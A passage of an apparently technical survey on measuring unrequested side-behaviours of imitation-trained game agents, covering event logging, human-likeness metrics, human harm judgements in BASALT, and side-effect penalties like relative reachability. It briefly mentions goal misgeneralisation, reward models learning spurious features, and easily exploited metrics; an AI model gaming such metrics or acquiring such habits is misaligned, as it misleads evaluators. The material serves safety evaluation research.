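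The last result may mean that the instruction turned wandering into travel in one direction. Lifshitz and colleagues describe running around and exploring as VPT's default behaviour, but they measured the greatest distance from the starting point, so an agent that wanders in circles scores badly. This explanation fits their observation that the ability to travel far hardly improved after the first 20 million frames of training, while wood and dirt collection only began to improve rapidly after 60 million.

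One comparison also measures behaviour off target. The team counted the dirt that STEVE-1 collected under different instructions:

| Instruction | Average dirt collected |
|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 |

When told to collect seeds, the agent gathered nearly a third as much dirt as when told to get dirt. This may be due more to poor aim than to a tendency to seek out dirt. Seeds come from grass, and Baker and colleagues, who saw a similar pattern in their caption experiment, point out that it is easy to hit the ground by mistake. Either way, digging up the ground is a side effect of collecting seeds, and someone counting only the seeds would have missed it.

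Instructions can also introduce new kinds of wrong behaviour. When Lifshitz and colleagues showed STEVE-1 a clip of someone punching a cow, it sometimes ran to the nearest animal and punched that instead. They call this one of its most common mistakes and relate it to goal misgeneralisation. This flexibility is useful if there is no cow nearby, but otherwise the agent may hurt the wrong animal. They report that overgeneralising became less common with more training data, though their example involves trees. They also warn that unwanted tendencies from pre-training can remain after an agent learns to follow instructions.

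### Preferences

Sometimes a designer wants an agent to keep one human habit and drop the others. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, tried this in Bleeding Edge, an online game for two teams of four. Players leave a small starting island by one of three jump pads, which throw them onto different parts of the main island. People use all three pads, but the researchers wanted an agent that always used the same one.

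Researchers trained a policy to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary human play. It reached one of the three pads in 56% of runs and favoured the middle one, as people do. They then fine-tuned it on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, which raised its success rate to 89% and spread its choices more evenly.

Next came the preferences. In principle, a designer watches pairs of runs and says which is better. Here, a program made the choices. It preferred runs that reached the chosen pad to runs that reached another pad, and preferred those to runs that reached none. Within each group, it preferred shorter runs. From these choices the researchers trained a reward model, a network that gives each run a score r. It assumes that the probability of preferring run A to run B is

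1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. About 100 comparisons were enough for it to agree with the program on more than 90% of new pairs. The agent then played 9,600 runs, roughly a day of play, while training made high-scoring runs more likely.

This worked well for the left pad, but for the right pad the agent succeeded only about 40% of the time after a day. The earlier fine-tuning on 300 runs had made the agent more successful, but it had also removed some of the variety that this stage needed. Only 1% of the fine-tuned agent's runs that reached the right pad had started on the right-hand side. From those starting points the agent rarely went right, so it rarely earned the reward for doing so. Jelley and colleagues solved this by first training the agent to imitate the 20% of runs that the reward model scored highest. The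 agent then learned to use the right pad consistently within the same amount of play.

The agent kept one useful behaviour that was absent from the fine-tuning runs. When it missed a pad and hit the wall behind it, it sometimes turned round and tried again, while an agent trained only on the 300 runs kept running into the wall. The researchers noticed this while watching the agents but did not count how often it happened. The behaviour most likely came from pre-training, where players do miss pads and turn back.

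Preference training can also reward the wrong feature. For contrast, the researchers built reward models that did not use the agent's processing of the images. For the right pad, these models got worse with more comparisons and eventually agreed with the program only about 20% of the time, well below chance. The researchers suggest that the models learned to give higher scores to short runs from the bottom-left starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to the right pad had begun. An agent trained with such a model could acquire a habit that nobody preferred.

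Jelley and colleagues also tried a KL penalty and found it unnecessary, probably because they changed only the last part of the network, which kept the agent close to its original behaviour. The other routes may therefore be suppressed more than erased. Each test run ended when the agent reached a pad or ran out of time, so the experiment doesn't show whether training the agent to go left on the first island changed its behaviour in the rest of the match.

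## How can side-behaviours be found and counted in ordinary play?

Most developers record only whether an agent completed its task, so they have no figures for what else it did. An evaluator can get these figures by logging everything the agent does in ordinary episodes, setting aside what the task required, and comparing how often the agent does the remaining things with how often people or other agents do them.

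### Logging more than the task

For an agent told to gather wood in Minecraft, the procedure could look like this:

1. Before watching any play, write down what the task requires. Gathering wood requires walking, looking around and hitting trees, and making an axe helps. The list should come first because it is easy to find a reason for almost anything after seeing an agent do it.
2. Log the agent's position, view direction and key presses at every step. Also log each game event with its time and place, including blocks broken or placed, items gained or lost, chests opened, and damage dealt (and to whom).
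3. Flag every event that isn't on the list. Also flag long stretches without any listed event, because an agent that stands idle produces no events to flag.
4. Count the flagged events by type, both per hour and per opportunity. For looted chests, an opportunity might be a village that the agent reached.
5. Log a reference in the same way, such as people doing the same task, and compare the rates.

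Minecraft keeps some totals for each player, such as creatures killed and chests opened. But these totals don't include when or where each event happened, so we can't use them to tell a looted village chest from one the agent placed itself.

Not every flagged event is a side-behaviour. Killing a cow serves the task if the agent is about to starve, so the log should include the agent's hunger. Human judges must separately assess whether a frequent behaviour does any harm.

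Some tasks also specify what the agent should leave alone. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes four Minecraft tasks from the BASALT research competition, one of which is to build a house in a village without damaging the village. An agent that knocks down a village wall during that task has broken the instruction. *BEDD* also contains 361 hours of people doing the four tasks, so an evaluator can compare an agent with people who had the same goal.

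Those recordings contain images, key presses and mouse movements, but no list of game events. Milani and colleagues therefore estimate distance by counting the steps on which the player holds a movement key, and blocks placed by counting right clicks. People right-clicked about 180 times when building a house and between 20 and 40 times when making a waterfall or an animal pen. An agent that never right-clicks has built nothing, and one that hardly moves has probably not found a cave.

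Both stand-ins can miss side-behaviours. An agent that walks into a wall for a minute holds a movement key the whole time. Right clicks also open chests. The players in these recordings seldom opened chests, but a looting agent might open many and so reach a normal number of clicks without building much. Milani and colleagues suggest watching these counts during training but warn against training an agent to maximise them, because they are easy to exploit. An agent rewarded for right clicks could earn its reward by clicking at the air.

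### What to compare the counts with

A count means little without a comparison, and different comparisons answer different questions.

Comparing an agent with human players shows whether it does something more or less often than they do, but the result depends on which players the evaluator chooses. After Pearce and Zhu fine-tuned their Counter-Strike agent on one expert, its routes were closer to the expert's than the built-in bot's were. But the agent's routes were farther from the public players' routes than the bot's were, at a distance of 0.941 compared with 0.624. An evaluator who had only the public players as a reference would have concluded that the bot was more humanlike than the agent.

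We can find out what fine-tuning changed by comparing the fine-tuned agent with its pre-trained version in the same worlds. If VPT's house-building version opens three times as many chests per village as the foundation model, fine-tuning has increased looting, regardless of how often people loot. This comparison takes relatively little work because it requires no new training or human players.

An agent that presses random keys shows how often something happens by accident. Opening a chest takes one right click in the right place, so such an agent will open a few if it starts beside them. But it is a poor reference for anything that requires repeating the same action many times in a row. Baker and colleagues point out that collecting a log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when the agent already faces a tree. If a random agent attacks on half of all steps, the chance that 60 given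 steps are all attacks is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. A stricter reference would replay stretches of recorded human key presses regardless of what is on the screen. It would hold keys down for as long as people do, so any remaining difference between it and the trained agent would come from how the trained agent responds to the game.

None of these comparisons shows whether particular recordings caused a behaviour. To find out, a researcher has to remove the suspect recordings and train again, as in the test suggested earlier for the house-building recordings. The researcher should also train a third agent with the same amount of footage removed at random, because less data could itself make the agent worse at reaching villages.

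However, retraining takes a lot of computation. VPT's foundation model took about nine days on 720 graphics processors, or more than 150,000 processor-hours. Most researchers could run this test only with a much smaller clone or by repeating just the fine-tuning.

### The ratio of agent rate to human rate

The simplest summary of a comparison with people is the ratio

R = (agent's events ÷ agent's hours of play) / (people's events ÷ people's hours of play).

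VPT's foundation model made 0.19 crafting tables an hour and the hired players made 5.44, so R is 0.19/5.44, or about 0.035. After fine-tuning on house-building, the model made about 40 an hour, which raised R to about 7.4.

We would expect a ratio near 1 if the agent copied the behaviour faithfully, in which case a developer who doesn't want the behaviour has to change the data or add another form of training. The ratio can also be near 1 by coincidence, for example if an agent reaches half as many villages as people do but raids twice the share of those it reaches.

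A ratio well above 1 means the agent does something more often than the people in the comparison. It may be repeating its own last action, or fine-tuning may have amplified a habit. Null actions made up 35% of human play but often more than 95% of play by VPT's early clones, a ratio of about 2.7.

A ratio well below 1 often means that the agent lacks the skill or seldom gets the opportunity to do something, so it doesn't show that the agent is less inclined to do it. Suppose people reach two villages an hour and raid half of them, while an agent reaches one village every two hours and raids 80% of them. The agent makes 0.4 raids an hour compared with 1 for people, so R is 0.4. But per village it raids 1.6 times as often as they do. On a server with so many villages that the agent reached them as often as people do, it would make more raids than they do.

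All these readings assume that the agent copied the people it is compared with, but VPT learned from web videos and its crafting tables were compared with those of hired players. During training, the policy's loss on the web videos kept falling, while its loss on the hired players' recordings began to rise after 7 of the 30 passes through the data. Baker and colleagues suggest that the hired players may have played differently or that their recordings may have looked different. The 0.035 therefore reflects the agent's lack of skill and possibly also a difference between the two groups of people. Separating the two would require counting crafting tables in a sample of the web videos.

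If people never show the behaviour, the ratio has no finite value. About once every ten minutes, Pearce and Zhu's agent got into a position it couldn't recover from, which presumably almost never happens to a person. Reporting both rates is better in such cases.

The ratio also shows whether bots do something more or less often than people, which some published measures do not. *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024) compares how often bots and people flank an opponent or spread out as a team, and reports the absolute percentage error, |R − 1| × 100%. An error of 40% could therefore mean that the bots do it too little (R = 0.6) or too much (R = 1.4).

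### Measuring exploration

Wandering produces few game events, so an evaluator has to measure it from the agent's positions. The most common measure is coverage, the share of the map that the agent visits. *Preference-conditioned Pixel-based AI Agent For Game Testing* (Abdelfattah, Brown and Zhang, 2023) measured the percentage of a large virtual park that its agent explored in 45 episodes of 2,000 steps. Each episode started at a different random place, which matters because an agent that always starts beside a wall may cover little ground for that reason alone.

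Distance can mean the length of the agent's path or how far it gets from its starting point. Reporting both shows whether the agent moves to a new area or paces back and forth.

Neither coverage nor distance shows how evenly the agent divides its time. Entropy does. The evaluator lays a grid over the map, works out the share of time p that the agent spends in each square, and calculates

H = −Σ p log p, summed over the squares.

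If entropy H is calculated with natural logarithms, e raised to the power H can be read as the effective number of squares the agent uses. Suppose two agents each visit 100 squares. One spends 1% of its time in each, so its effective number is 100. The other spends 90% of its time in one square and divides the rest equally among the other 99, so its entropy is about 0.78 and its effective number is about 2.2. Both agents have the same coverage, even though the second mostly stays in one place. Entropy depends on the size of the squares, so an evaluator has to use the same grid for every agent and for people.

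*CCPT* (Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues, 2022), a study of automatic game testing, compared the coverage of agents rewarded for imitating people, for curiosity, or for both. During training, the agents rewarded only for imitation reached 0.84 million different states, those rewarded only for curiosity reached 2.39 million, and those rewarded for both reached 1.91 million. A developer who has such figures for a particular game can judge whether a clone's coverage is closer to an imitator's or an explorer's. As with the household robots, the developer should read coverage alongside the agent's success rate.

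### Measuring likeness to people

A similarity measure can reveal that an agent behaves unlike people even if nobody knows what to count. However, it misses habits the agent has copied faithfully, because an agent that loots as often as people do looks normal.

Some faults are so unlike human play that an evaluator can look for them without human recordings. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests starting with a negative definition of humanlike behaviour, which rules out agents that shake the camera rapidly, spin aimlessly or repeat small movements without getting anywhere. A short program can find all three in a log of positions and view directions.

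Finding finer differences in camera movement requires comparing it with people's. Spick and colleagues compared how fast the view turned in Doom, how fast that speed changed (acceleration), and how fast the acceleration changed (jerk). The table gives the distance from the human distribution, where zero means identical.

| | Imitation-trained agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.021 | 0.141 |
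| Acceleration | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Jerk | 0.026 | 0.057 |

The imitation-trained agent was closer to people on all three, but only slightly closer in acceleration. Spick and colleagues suggest this is because its training did not directly teach it how quickly to change speed. An evaluator who measured only speed would have overestimated how humanlike the agent was.

Maps of where players spend their time can hide local faults. In *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, the movement model's map was 1.8 to 1.9 times closer to human play than the maps of two other kinds of bot. But the model couldn't turn corners as sharply as people, which caused particular trouble in a place where tight turns led to stairs.

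Other measures compare the actions themselves. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained agents to play Super Mario Bros. and used two of them. The first is action agreement, the share of recorded human situations in which the agent's most likely action is the one the person took. The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between how often people and the agent take each action overall:

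JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M is the average of P and Q.

It is zero when both take every action equally often.

| Training | Action agreement | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1.5% | 0.643 |
| Imitation only | 39.7% | 0.103 |
| Reward, then reward and imitation together | 32.4% | 0.218 |

The agents trained only by imitation did best on both measures. But Arimura and colleagues had wanted three distinct styles of play (running, killing enemies and collecting coins), and these agents hardly differed in actual play. They were also less skilled than the agents first trained with rewards.

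Both measures can miss side-behaviours completely. If 70 players in 100 head for a tree and 30 for a village, a perfect clone's most likely action is to head for the tree, which matches people 70% of the time. A clone that never visits villages gets the same score. The divergence ignores the situation in which an action occurs, so an agent that hits villagers as often as people hit trees still has the right rate of attacks.

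### Training a network to spot the agent

An evaluator can avoid choosing what to compare by training a classifier, a network that learns to tell recordings of people from recordings of the agent. If the classifier does no better than chance on new recordings, the agent is hard to distinguish from people, at least for that network.

*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) describes classifiers for agents trained with rewards to walk to a target in a commercial game. The classifiers used the agent's position, a top-down drawing of its path, the video, or a compressed image of the video. The researchers also asked 60 people to watch pairs of videos and pick the one more likely to show a human player. They were right in 84% of comparisons with one agent and 77% with another.

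Classifiers can also learn differences that have nothing to do with how the agent plays. The human players had to end each recording by hand and stood still for a moment as they did so, so the researchers cut the last one to three seconds. Otherwise, a classifier could have scored well just by looking for the pause. The researchers also tested on players who were not in the training recordings, so that the classifier couldn't rely on recognising individuals. Classifiers that used only positions were less accurate in validation than the others but less prone to overfitting.

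High accuracy can also be misleading when one group is much larger than the other. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 93,195 matches of a turn-based tactical game. People took part in fewer than 4% of the matches, so a classifier that always answered "bot" would nearly always be right. The researchers therefore report the F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that the classifier finds with the share of its answers for that group that are correct. They average the scores for people and bots, giving both equal weight. The classifier's average F1 score was 0.92. It found 81% of the human players, and 87% of the players it labelled human were human.

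A classifier can detect a difference without identifying it, but training versions on different inputs can help narrow it down. In the tactical game, a version that received only running counts, such as damage dealt and grenades used, scored 0.88, while one that received only maps scored 0.59, so most of the difference was in events rather than positions. One of the counts was damage to a player's own side. The researchers had seen a bot shoot through its teammate to kill the last enemy, which wins the match but is something people rarely do. The bots in this game planned their moves and did not learn from people, so the scores don't carry over to clones, but the same method would work for them.

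### Finding behaviours nobody thought to list

An event log contains only the types of event someone chose to record. To find behaviours it misses, researchers can group whole runs by similarity and look at what each group has in common. Earlier researchers grouped players by summary statistics, which discard the order of events. Ingram, van Alten and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Diverse Play-Style-Centric Agents through Behavioural Cloning*, use a network that compresses each run into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the run from it. Because the list has to capture how the run unfolds, similar runs get similar lists, which a clustering program can group. The team applied this method to a simple grid game, a dungeon game and Super Mario, and then trained a separate clone on each group.

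To find side-behaviours, an evaluator could sort agent and human runs into groups by similarity. A group made up almost entirely of agent runs would suggest that the agent does something people don't. A mixed group might still reveal looting as a style that people and the agent share. A person has to watch a few runs from each group to identify the behaviour. A rare or brief act, such as one blow at a villager in an hour of play, probably won't affect the grouping.

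Sestini and colleagues instead flag runs that are unlike the demonstrations. They score each step's novelty with the same kind of prediction error that is used as a curiosity bonus, and flag a run if its average score is above a threshold. Agents trained with their mixed method found 13 bugs in a game level, and the score flagged all 13. Agents trained only to be curious found 10, but the score flagged only 3, because these agents had no demonstrations to return to and normal routes looked as novel as strange ones. The bugs were faults in the level, but the same score could pick out unusual behaviour by an agent. Because it is averaged over a whole run, it too could miss a brief act.

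Video-language models, which take in video and answer questions about it in words, can describe play without a fixed list. An evaluator could ask one to describe each minute of play and then search the descriptions for anything the task didn't require. Luo and colleagues collect recent accuracy figures, though these come from tests on faulty games and not on odd agents:

- In VideoGameQA-Bench (2025), the best model was right 45.2% of the time when it had to compare images to spot unintended visual changes.
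- On 41 hours of footage from the games industry, a model tested by Lu and colleagues in 2026 had an accuracy of 72%, but on average only half of its alarms were real faults.
- In PlaytestArena (2026), a model that played browser games and judged them agreed with people on 87.9% of criteria.

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because two judges who both usually answer "fine" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

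κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

PlaytestArena's κ was 0.66, which implies chance agreement of about 64%. The model achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over chance.

False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose villagers come under attack in 1% of one-minute clips, and a model detects 90% of these attacks but also raises an alarm in 5% of the other clips. In 10,000 clips it will find 90 of the 100 attacks and raise 495 false alarms, so only 15% of its alarms will be right. Anyone who used the alarms as a count would overestimate the rate almost sixfold. If people have checked enough clips to know the model's error rates, the true rate can be recovered as

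(share of clips with an alarm − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate),

which here is (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. However, if the false-alarm rate were really 4.5%, this calculation would give 1.6%, so even a small mistake about the error rate matters a lot.

It is therefore better to use the model to find side-behaviours and the event log to count them. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 test on 100 games built by AI agents, in which programs that checked the game directly had a balanced accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 78.4% for a model that watched video. Once a description includes the agent hitting villagers, for example, the evaluator can add "damage to villagers" to the log and count it exactly.

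### How many episodes are enough?

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of episodes, the chance of missing it in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs in one episode in 500, the chance of missing it in 100 episodes is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, we need

n = log(0.05)/log(1 − p),

which is about 1,500 episodes. If each takes 15 minutes on one CPU, that comes to some 375 CPU-hours, or less than eight hours on 50 CPUs.

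| Behaviour occurs in | Chance that 100 episodes miss it | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 episode in 10 | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 13% | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 82% | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 96% | about 7,500 |

If a behaviour never appears in n episodes, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. If someone had logged the events in Baker and colleagues' 2,500 hour-long episodes, they could therefore have ruled out any behaviour that occurs in more than about 1 in 800 episodes. The 150 attempts in NitroGen's evaluation could have ruled out only behaviours that occur in more than 2% of attempts.

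Comparing two agents usually takes more episodes than seeing a behaviour once. Suppose one agent raids a village in 5% of episodes and another in 10%. We want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference between agents that are in fact the same. The usual formula for the number of episodes per agent is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

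where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 5% and 10%, this gives about 435 episodes per agent. With rates of 0.5% and 1%, it gives about 4,670, even though one agent still raids twice as often as the other. When a behaviour is that rare, it may be cheaper to stage the situation than to wait for it.

The ratio R also needs a margin of error. If an agent makes 40 raids in 400 hours and people make 20 in 400 hours, R is 2. Assuming the raids are independent, the standard error of log R is √(1/40 + 1/20), or about 0.27, so the 95% interval for R runs from about 1.2 to 3.4. We could be fairly confident that the agent raids more often than people, but the true ratio could be well below or above 2.

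Raids are not independent, though, because an agent that finds a village may open six chests in a minute. Six chests in one episode are much weaker evidence of a habit than one chest in each of six episodes. The evaluator can allow for this by repeatedly drawing a random sample of whole episodes from the log, with replacement, and measuring how much R varies between samples. Arimura and colleagues resampled whole human recordings in this way to estimate the uncertainty in action agreement.

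Checking many types of event can produce false findings. If an evaluator compares 100 types at the 5% level and the agent is identical to the reference in all of them, about five will appear to differ. A stricter threshold for each type prevents most of these false findings but makes real differences harder to detect. The evaluator could also search half of the episodes for suspicious behaviours, then use the other half to test only those behaviours. If the search found three, the second half would need three comparisons instead of 100.

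## How can one tell whether a side-behaviour does harm?

An event log can show that an agent broke three doors in an hour, but not whether this did harm. If a user asked the agent to pull down a ruin, breaking the doors was part of the task. Researchers have tried to judge harm either by asking people who watch the agent play or by calculating how much the agent's actions limit what can still happen in the game world.

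### Asking people to watch

The most detailed example of the first approach comes from the 2022 BASALT competition. Its four Minecraft tasks have no reward, only a written description:

- Find a cave within three minutes, without digging down to one.
- Build a waterfall and "photograph" it by ending the game while looking at it, within five minutes.
- Build a pen beside a village house and put at least two animals of one kind in it, within five minutes.
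- Build a house that matches the others in a village, within twelve minutes.

The same act can be harmful, permitted or required, depending on the task's instructions. The two village tasks forbid harming the village. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces their instructions, which give three examples of harm: taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. But players may reshape the ground to make room and kill animals of the wrong kind that get into the pen. In *MCU* (2023), another set of tests for Minecraft agents, one task is to hunt a sheep.

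The organisers ran every agent in the same worlds and showed pairs of videos to paid online workers who had passed a quiz on Minecraft. They discarded 417 poor answers, such as those with irrelevant justifications, which left 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers. The videos showed 17 players: 13 competition entries, a cloned baseline, an agent that acted at random, and two human experts from the research team.

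Judges chose the better player, explained their choice in at least 100 characters, and answered more specific questions. For the village tasks, one question was whether the player had harmed the village, with the same three examples. Judges could mark either player or both, without having to compare them on this point.

### How comparisons become ratings

The organisers turned the overall choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of online games. It describes each player's skill by a bell curve with a mean μ, the current estimate, and a standard deviation σ, the uncertainty. Each comparison counts as a match, which can end in a draw. After a win, the system uses Bayes' theorem to raise the winner's mean and lower the loser's, and it changes them more when the result is surprising. If we ignore draws, the probability that player A does better than player B is

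Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² + 2β²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β describes how much a player's performance varies from match to match.

Judges who rate human-likeness may also be rating competence. For example, *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021) used TrueSkill to score 268 comparisons by seven judges, whose questions included which player was more human-like. On that question, a clone trained only on human play scored 20.1 (uncertainty 2.0), and an agent that followed mostly hand-written steps scored 26.0 (uncertainty 1.6). With TrueSkill's usual β of about 4.2, judges would find the hand-written agent more human-like about 82% of the time. The researchers attribute the clone's low score to its lack of a routine for escaping from water and other obstacles.

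For the 2022 competition, the organisers rescaled the ratings so that zero is the average player in each task and one unit is roughly a standard deviation.

| Player | Animal pen | Village house | Average of all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| First human expert | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Cloned baseline | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
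| Random agent | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The behavioural-cloning baseline was VPT fine-tuned on recordings of the tasks. GoUp, the winner, used a fine-tuned VPT to move around but built houses with a hand-written program. UniTeam searched the recordings for a situation similar to its current one and copied what the player did next.

### Little activity, little harm

These ratings show who did the tasks better, not who did harm. Milani and colleagues show the harm answers for these six players in a bar chart, without giving the figures in the text, but they state that no learned agent outperformed the human experts on any question, including harm. So the learned agents did much less of what the tasks required without causing less harm than the experts. However, the experts may have caused almost no harm, in which case an agent could hardly have caused less.

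Milani and colleagues advise researchers to check that the random agent scores poorly on every question except harm, because an agent that does very little also does little damage. One judge in the pen task complained about a player that "did nothing and still behaved like a bot", and such a player would leave the village undamaged.

An incompetent agent can still do some kinds of harm. A random agent seldom keeps up an attack long enough to break a wall, but it can hit a villager with a single click.

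Evaluators should report harm and competence side by side. Suppose agent A harms the village in 5% of runs and builds a house in 2%, while agent B harms it in 15% and builds a house in 60%. A does harm in fewer runs, but it does so 2.5 times for every house it builds, compared with 0.25 for B. If A's developers make it better at building, its harm per run may also rise, as village raids did when Baker and colleagues fine-tuned VPT to build houses.

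### What the judges could miss

The harm question doesn't mention looting chests, so some judges may have counted it as harm and others not. Anyone can search the judges' written explanations, about 114,000 words in all, for words like "chest" or "stole", which may help show how they treated looting.

The question also doesn't measure how severe the harm is, so a player who takes one chicken gets the same mark as one who attacks every villager. Milani and colleagues list only "left", "right" and "both" as answers, so a judge who skipped the question may be hard to distinguish from one who saw no harm.

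Judges could easily miss a brief act. They spent a little over six minutes on average on a pair of house-building videos, including writing their explanation. Each video could last up to twelve minutes, so they probably didn't watch every one in full at normal speed. An event log could help judges find the moments when something broke or someone got hurt.

The number of answers also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The village tasks account for 1,645 comparisons, which gave judges 3,290 chances to mark a player for harm, or about 194 per player. But these cover only about 20 runs per player, one in each of ten worlds for each task. Even if judges saw no harm in any of an agent's 20 runs, its true rate of harmful runs could be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence.

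### Do judges agree?

Judges called the overall result a draw in about 44% of comparisons in the village tasks, compared with 28% for finding a cave and 31% for the waterfall. The organisers take this to mean that the agents were harder to tell apart in the village tasks. The draw rates don't show whether two judges who watched the same run would agree about harm.

The released answers could show this. There were about 340 village videos, so each received about ten harm judgements on average. If h out of n judges marked a video for harm, the chance that two of them, picked at random, agree is

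[h(h − 1) + (n − h)(n − h − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

If eight of ten judges mark a video as showing harm, the share of pairs of judges who agree is (56 + 2)/90, or 64%. Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, averages this share over all the videos and corrects it for chance. The result would show how consistently people apply the word "harm". Low agreement would mean that the question needs to be more specific.

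Developers who want to replace human judges with a vision-language model, as *MCU* does for task performance, could test the model on the same videos. They would need to check that it agrees with the judges about harm as well as about who built the better house, because a model can recognise a house and still miss an attack on a villager.

A test of human-likeness, such as the Navigation Turing Test, can't show whether a side-behaviour does harm either, since a clone that loots as often as people do looks normal whether or not the looting does harm. Milani and colleagues suggest combining this kind of test with BASALT, but they also ask whether an agent should resemble a novice or an expert.

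### Calculating what an agent puts out of reach

The second approach doesn't require anyone to list every kind of harm in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the problem with a vase and an omelette. An agent that breaks a vase on its way across a room could have walked round it, but an agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward instead of forbidding all irreversible acts:

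r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here s is the state of the world, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far apart they are, and β (unrelated to the β in TrueSkill) sets how heavily the difference is penalised. With a suitable β, the penalty is larger than the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking into the vase, but smaller than the reward for the omelette. A purely cloned agent has no reward to subtract the penalty from, but an evaluator can still calculate d from what the agent did.

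The measure depends on how easily a capable agent could get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N], taken over all policies,

where N is the number of steps needed and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes slow routes count for less. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. With γ = 1, only permanent losses count.

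One could simply measure how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But after any irreversible change, that measure is already at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases counts no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over the states x,

where |S| is the number of states. The more possibilities an action removes, the higher the score.

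### A door and a berry bush

Suppose a small village has one door, which is whole or broken, and one berry bush, which is ripe or bare, so there are four possible states. Breaking the door or picking the berries takes one step, the berries grow back in ten steps, and nobody can repair the door. The table shows how reachable each state is, for γ = 0.99, after the agent does nothing, picks the berries or breaks the door.

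| State to reach | After doing nothing | After picking berries | After breaking the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door whole, bush ripe | 1 | 0.904 | 0 |
| Door whole, bush bare | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Door broken, bush ripe | 0.99 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Door broken, bush bare | 0.980 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Picking the berries reduces the reachability of the first state by 0.096 and of the third by 0.086, an average loss of about 0.05 over four states. Breaking the door reduces the reachability of the first state by 1 and of the second by 0.99, an average loss of about 0.50. By this measure, breaking the door is about 11 times worse, although nobody specified that doors matter more than berries. With γ = 1, the door would still score 0.50, but the berries would score zero because they grow back.

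Relative reachability becomes less sensitive as damage accumulates. In a village with many doors that can't be repaired, breaking k of them makes a share 1 − (1/2)^k of the possible combinations of broken and intact doors unreachable. Breaking the first door adds 0.50 to the score, the second adds 0.25 and the tenth adds about 0.001. An evaluator who cares about every door should score each one separately and add up the results.

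Looting is a more serious problem for these measures. An agent that empties a chest can put the items back, so the full chest is still reachable and the score is close to zero. The same is true if the agent knocks out a Minecraft door and keeps it. The measures are based on what the agent itself could still do, but the looting harms someone else. One remedy would be to calculate what a new player, arriving with nothing, could still reach. That player couldn't refill the chest with items the agent took away, so looting would raise the score.

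### Attainable utility

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposes a related method that considers how well an agent could pursue other goals. Krakovna and colleagues write its measure as

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/|R|) Σ |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|, summed over a set R of extra reward functions r,

where V_r(s) is the most reward of type r that an agent could collect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less.

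Suppose the same village has two extra rewards, one giving a point for each step the door is whole and the other a point for each step the bush is ripe. With a discount of 0.99 per step, each reward totals 100 points if the agent does nothing. Breaking the door reduces the first total from 100 to 0, an average change of 50 across the two rewards. Picking the berries removes ten steps of the second reward, about 9.6 points, for an average change of 4.8. Breaking the door is again the more serious loss, by a factor of about ten.

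The extra rewards don't have to describe anything people value. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that agents avoided side effects in simple environments even when the extra rewards were random. Random rewards work because an act that closes off many possibilities tends to affect many goals, whatever they are. When evaluating village damage, though, it seems safer to include rewards for things other players need.

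*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which returns to this method, describes the penalty for a single action a as

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)|, summed over the extra rewards i,

where Q_i is the most reward of type i an agent can expect after taking an action, and a₀ is a baseline action. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, which helps to avoid giving the agent a reason to protect or manipulate particular abilities. For an evaluator, this means that an agent that repairs a broken door gets a score for changing the village, just like one that breaks it. Relative reachability as defined above ignores gains. Someone looking for harm will usually want to count losses only, while someone looking for any unrequested change will want both.

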